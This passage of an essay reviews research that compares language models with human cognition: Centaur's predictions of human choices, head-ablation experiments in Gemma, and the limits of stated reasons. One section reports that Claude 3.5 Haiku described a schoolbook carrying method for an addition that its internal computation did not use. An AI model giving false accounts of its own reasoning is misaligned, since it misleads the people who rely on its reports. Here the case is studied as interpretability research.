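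The rankings differed on ownership, but there Gemini was closer to what professional fact-checkers do. Comparing Gemini with fact-checkers instead of untrained readers might have made this difference much smaller. A ranking also shows what someone thinks should matter, which may not be what decides their verdict. Researchers could test this by removing the ownership details from copies of the same sites and seeing whose verdicts change.

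### What a stated reason is worth

People are often wrong about their own reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

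Models can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers at once. The researchers built a stand-in for the network with parts that are easier to interpret, and followed which parts contributed to the answer. One path estimated the total, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

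Anthropic suggested that Claude had learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them. Someone who actually carried the 1 would give the same answer and explanation as Claude. Asking both for their reasons would therefore make them seem more alike without revealing that their methods differ.

The trace also has limits, because the stand-in only approximates the real network, and one sum is weak evidence about longer problems, where a model can write out its steps and use them. But it does show that a plausible explanation can be false. Stated reasons are more useful as a source of predictions. For example, if Gemini follows its stated rule about colour numbers, changing which number stands for which colour should change its answer. Researchers can test that without asking Gemini to explain itself.

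### Predicting what people will choose

A model that predicts human choices may be useful even if it works differently from the human mind. Similarly, tide tables predicted the time of high water centuries before anyone could explain the tides.

Centaur, which did unremarkably in CogGym, is the best-known model of this kind. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the text before it, then tested it on participants whose data they had left out of training.

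The researchers scored the predictions by averaging −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each choice a person made. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (about 56%), and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks scored 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a task with two, or used a kind of reasoning test that was missing from its training.

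In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur was using the experiments' instructions at all. On four tasks, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. A person would presumably obey the order, but Centaur kept predicting the choices that people had made under the original instructions. It still did better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they also removed the task descriptions, leaving little more than the sequence of choices, it still did better on two.

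The likely explanation is that people's choices contain patterns that anyone can predict without knowing the task. For example, many people repeat their last choice or alternate between options. Centaur seems to have learned such patterns, along with what people usually do in these particular experiments. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raised a related objection after finding that Centaur could repeat up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. This is unsurprising for a language model, but a model of the human mind should have the same limit as people.

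Centaur's defenders can reasonably reply that its predictions were generally best with the original instructions, so it did use them to some extent. Habits such as repeating a choice are also part of human behaviour, and a model that ignored them would predict that behaviour less well. Centaur's training data also included no participants who were told to give the same answer every time. Liu and Ding's experiment shows that Centaur doesn't respond to instructions as people do, which rules out one strong claim about it but doesn't make its predictions useless.

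Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to search for mechanisms. In a task where people chose between products using expert ratings, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler theory predicted badly. They used these choices to find where the theory was incomplete, and revised it until it predicted almost as well as Centaur. The revised theory is short enough to read and test. Centaur was useful because it showed how much of people's behaviour was predictable, which does not require it to resemble a mind.

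### Looking inside the network

With an open model, researchers can also study the activity inside the network. Mondorf and colleagues did this with the ConceptARC puzzles and found that the activity was most similar for puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. Sharing a concept such as "inside and outside" mattered less. This is weak evidence that models organise the puzzles differently from people, because the only relevant human evidence is that one person, given the list of 16 concepts, matched 96.75% of the puzzles to the intended concept. People asked to sort the puzzles into their own groups might also group them by operation.

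A model may also show similar activity for similar puzzles without using those similarities to find its answer. Testing whether it uses them requires changing the activity and seeing what happens to the answer, as Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) did in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*.

Researchers wrote 433 short items about everyday events, each with two possible answers, and gave them to 142 people and 46 models. In one item, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. It is still north. People got 71% right on average, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 got 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, but their answers were less like people's than those of some weaker models.

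Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, matched people best, although it got only 61% right. The table compares Gemma with people on six of the eleven kinds of item. Gemma's score is the raw value it gave the right answer minus the raw value it gave the wrong one, so a negative score means it tended to give the wrong answer the higher value.

| | People right | Gemma's score |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
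| An action leaves the object's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
| Left, right, front or behind, distant landmark | 75% | 4.5 |
| Left, right, front or behind, nearby object | 67% | 1.3 |
| Compass directions, distant landmark | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass directions, nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |

Across all eleven kinds, each in two formats, the correlation between people's accuracy and Gemma's score was 0.89. Changing a single word could also make a large difference to people's answers. In another set of items, coffee or stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The expected answer is that the food or drink gets colder, since it isn't on the stove. For coffee, 79% of people chose "colder", but for stew fewer than 1% did.

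Careless clicking is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. Studdiford and Lupyan also showed a second group of people the questions they had missed again, and report that an earlier mistake multiplied the odds of a mistake the second time by 3.84. That figure is hard to interpret, because it needs a comparison with questions that people had first got right, and the described procedure repeated only the ones they had got wrong. (The size of this group is also given as both 70 and 49.)

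The participants came from Mechanical Turk, where Xu and Malkin later found signs of widespread AI use. Studdiford and Lupyan collected their main data in January 2025 and found no separate cluster of participants whose answers were suspiciously close to a model's.

### Finding and removing the responsible parts

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of Gemma that made its answers resemble people's. They concentrated on attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier words to the word the network is processing. (They often call them neurons, though each head contains many units.)

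For each item, they wrote three variants that changed the relation and therefore the right answer, such as "south of" for "north of". Three more changed a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a mountain for a painting. They ran Gemma on a variant and recorded the activity of one head. Then they ran it on the original item and replaced that head's activity with the recording, leaving the rest of the network to respond. If LD is the gap between the raw values of the right and wrong answers, the head's effect is:

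- effect = LD(original) − LD(original with the head's activity replaced)

A head is structure-sensitive if recordings from the changed relations have the larger average effect, and content-sensitive if recordings from the changed details do. Gemma had both kinds. The activity of content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy on new items better than the activity of structure-sensitive heads did, even after the researchers accounted for item type.

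In the main test, they switched off heads by setting each head's output to zero, starting with the most content-sensitive and going up to half of all the heads. They did the same with structure-sensitive heads and with heads chosen at random. Gemma's resemblance to people fell quickly when they removed content-sensitive heads. They estimated that its correlation with people's accuracy was about 0.20 lower than after removing the same number of structure-sensitive heads. Across the 15 models they examined, the difference was about 0.14. Removing structure-sensitive heads did less harm than removing random ones.

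The researchers concluded that Gemma and similar models answer like people because they match patterns in the content of a scene, even though they also represent its structure. The experiment is much stronger evidence about the models than a correlation between answers, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

However, the comparison with random heads doesn't rule out that general damage to the model caused some of the lost resemblance to people. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers of the network, where damage can disrupt everything that comes later, and removing them reduced the model's accuracy more than removing other heads did. Removing random heads from the same layers would show how much of the lost resemblance came from general damage.

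### From the model to people

Studdiford and Lupyan go further and argue that people also rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. They reason that people and models make the same mistakes, and that content-sensitive heads produce those mistakes in models, so a similar process is probably at work in people. The last step is again an inference from matching answers to a shared mechanism. They didn't intervene in anyone's thinking, and they acknowledge that they can't examine human representations directly.

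The match makes their explanation more plausible, because the mistakes are specific and few other theories would have predicted them. But they don't rule out at least one rival explanation. People who read that Ali turns on the stove may assume that the stove matters, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. People usually heat stew on a stove, but not coffee, so readers might suppose that Ali is about to heat the stew. That would be a sensible reading of an incomplete story, and it could come from a detailed understanding of kitchens and of why people mention things. The model could give the same answer because "stew" and "stove" often occur together with "warmer".

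Another version of the item could help separate these explanations. It would add that Ali turns on the stove to boil some eggs and leaves the stew on the table. If people chose "warmer" because they thought Ali was going to heat the stew, nearly all of them should now choose "colder". If the words "stew" and "stove" prompt the answer by themselves, many should still choose "warmer". Researchers could also give people less time, or have them remember a string of digits while they answer. If working out the structure of a scene takes effort and matching patterns doesn't, both changes should widen the differences in people's answers between coffee and stew, or between Chicago and a painting.

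Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can do more than complete patterns, since someone who makes one of these mistakes can step back and see that it is wrong. They also object to the common argument that models which make such mistakes aren't really reasoning, because by the same standard people wouldn't be either. They agree with Quattrociocchi that models complete patterns, and disagree mainly about people. Quattrociocchi thinks that human judgement works differently, while Studdiford and Lupyan think that much of it works the same way. Neither study measured the human process directly, so more experiments on models alone can't settle which view is right.
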